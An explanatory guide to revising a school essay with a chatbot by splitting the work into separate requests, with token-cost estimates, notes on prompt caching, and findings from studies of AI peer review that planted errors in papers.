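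In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, models did much better when they received everything at once. The result for the single message differs because the tasks were different. Laban's later messages added requirements to an answer that the model might already have attempted, while each of Mittal's instructions was complete, so the model could carry it out immediately and build on the result. This favours splitting a writer's work into complete tasks, such as "check the evidence in this draft", over revealing the requirements of one task bit by bit.

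The distinction between dependent and independent steps also applies to requests for comments on an essay, though Mittal's percentages, which are for a chain of 16 calculations, do not. Three requests about evidence, argument and clarity are independent if each includes the whole essay, so a bad reply to one doesn't affect the others. The steps are dependent if a chatbot outlines the essay, judges the structure from its outline, rewrites the essay according to that judgement and then checks its own rewrite. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, all four will be right only 66% of the time. A writer who corrects the outline before it is used removes one source of error from all the later steps.

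Starting a new conversation also shortens the context. The writer can paste in the full latest draft, which reflects every earlier revision. The draft doesn't explain the reasons for those changes, but the writer can include them in the brief.

### A plan for the school essay

The following plan combines the four ways of splitting. It assumes an essay with eight sections of about 1,340 tokens each, 300 tokens for the brief and the request together, and 400 tokens for an outline. Every request goes into a new conversation.

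| Step | Requests | Contents of each request | Input tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | 1 | Whole essay and brief | 11,000 |
| 2. Evidence, argument and clarity | 3 | Whole revised essay and brief | 33,000 |
| 3. Sentences | 8 | One section, outline and brief | 16,300 |
| 4. References | 0 | The writer checks them outside the chatbot | 0 |
| 5. Final reading | 1 | Whole essay and brief | 11,000 |
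| Total | 13 | | 71,300 |

**Structure.** The writer asks for the main point of each section, and then up to five problems with the order or balance of the essay. If the chatbot gives the wrong main point for a section, either it misread the section or the section is unclear. After revising, the writer corrects the outline by hand and adds the facts that later requests will need, including the page that defines "sleep debt" and the main details of Osei and Harland's study.

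**Evidence, argument and clarity.** The writer sends the same draft three times, with a different question each time: which claims go further than their evidence, what a parent who opposes later starts would object to, and which terms or sentences a parent might not understand. Each reply should quote the passage it concerns. Anthropic recommends putting long documents before the question and asking for relevant quotations before the answer. The advice is for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, about twice the length of this request, but it takes almost no effort to follow.

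These requests may not reveal what the essay leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several models and two commercial tools review them. There were seven errors that none of the systems found, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A list of the assignment's requirements is therefore useful alongside the chatbot's comments.

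**Sentences.** The writer revises the draft using the three replies, then sends one section at a time with the corrected outline. The outline makes the chatbot less likely to ask for material that is already in another section, but the chatbot can't use it to find contradictions in details the outline omits. The writer asks for original and suggested sentences side by side, as Nordmann recommends, and can also include an instruction from OpenAI's advice to academics, to revise for clarity "but do not add new claims".

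**References.** The writer looks up all 60 references and finds the passages that support the claims. A chatbot is a poor substitute for this. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors planted in the astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors. This check comes after the rewriting because a chatbot may add or alter references while it edits. If a chatbot supplied the original references, the writer should also check them before starting, since a section based on a false source may have to be cut.

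**Final reading.** The last request asks for contradictions, repetitions and anything else that would make a reader stop. The brief shouldn't list the recent changes, because the purpose is to see how the essay reads to someone who doesn't know its history. A different chatbot may catch errors the first one missed. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93. But a second chatbot will also add false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

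### The cost of the plan

Suppose the writer instead makes the same 13 requests in one long conversation, pasting in text only when it has changed. The writer pastes the whole essay three times and each section once more. Replies about the whole essay are 1,500 tokens long, and replies about a section are 300. Because the product resends the earlier messages with every request, the model processes about 423,000 input tokens, nearly six times as many as in the separate conversations.

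By the final reading, the input is about 52,700 tokens long, and the current draft makes up 20% of it, compared with 97% in a new conversation. The last reply brings the long conversation to 54,200 tokens, slightly more than the context window of ChatGPT's instant models on a Plus plan.

The difference in computation is smaller than these figures suggest. Companies can store the results of processing the beginning of a text and reuse them when the next request begins the same way, a method called prompt caching. Resending a conversation then takes less computation. Caching can also reduce what programmers who pay by the token are charged for the three requests in step 2, provided that the essay comes first and the question last. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* also advises developers to put repeated material first.

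For most writers, sorting the comments will take far more effort than sending the requests. If each request about the whole essay produces eight comments and each request about a section produces four, the plan yields 72 comments. Limiting them to five per whole-essay request and two per section request reduces the maximum to 41. At two minutes each, considering 41 comments still takes an hour and 22 minutes, not including time to make changes or check references.

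### When one request is better

A single request with the whole essay uses 11,000 input tokens, less than a sixth of what the plan uses. A single request makes more sense for a short text, such as a one-page letter, because dividing it gains little. It also suits an early draft that the writer may largely replace, if they only need to know whether the idea works.

A chatbot needs the whole text in one request to assess how the parts fit together. It can't judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence if it is given only the conclusion. Requirements that affect each other also belong in the same request. Suppose a writer wants to cut an essay to 6,000 words, keep every qualification and make it easier for parents to read. If the writer first asks only for a shorter essay, the chatbot may remove the qualifications, and restoring them later may make the essay too long again.

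Someone with half an hour to revise will probably get more from one request for the five most important problems than from 13 replies. A writer with more time can test whether splitting helps. They can send the draft in one request with three criteria under separate headings, then send the same draft in three requests with one criterion each, and count the correct and useful comments from each method. If the separate requests add only minor points, one request is enough.
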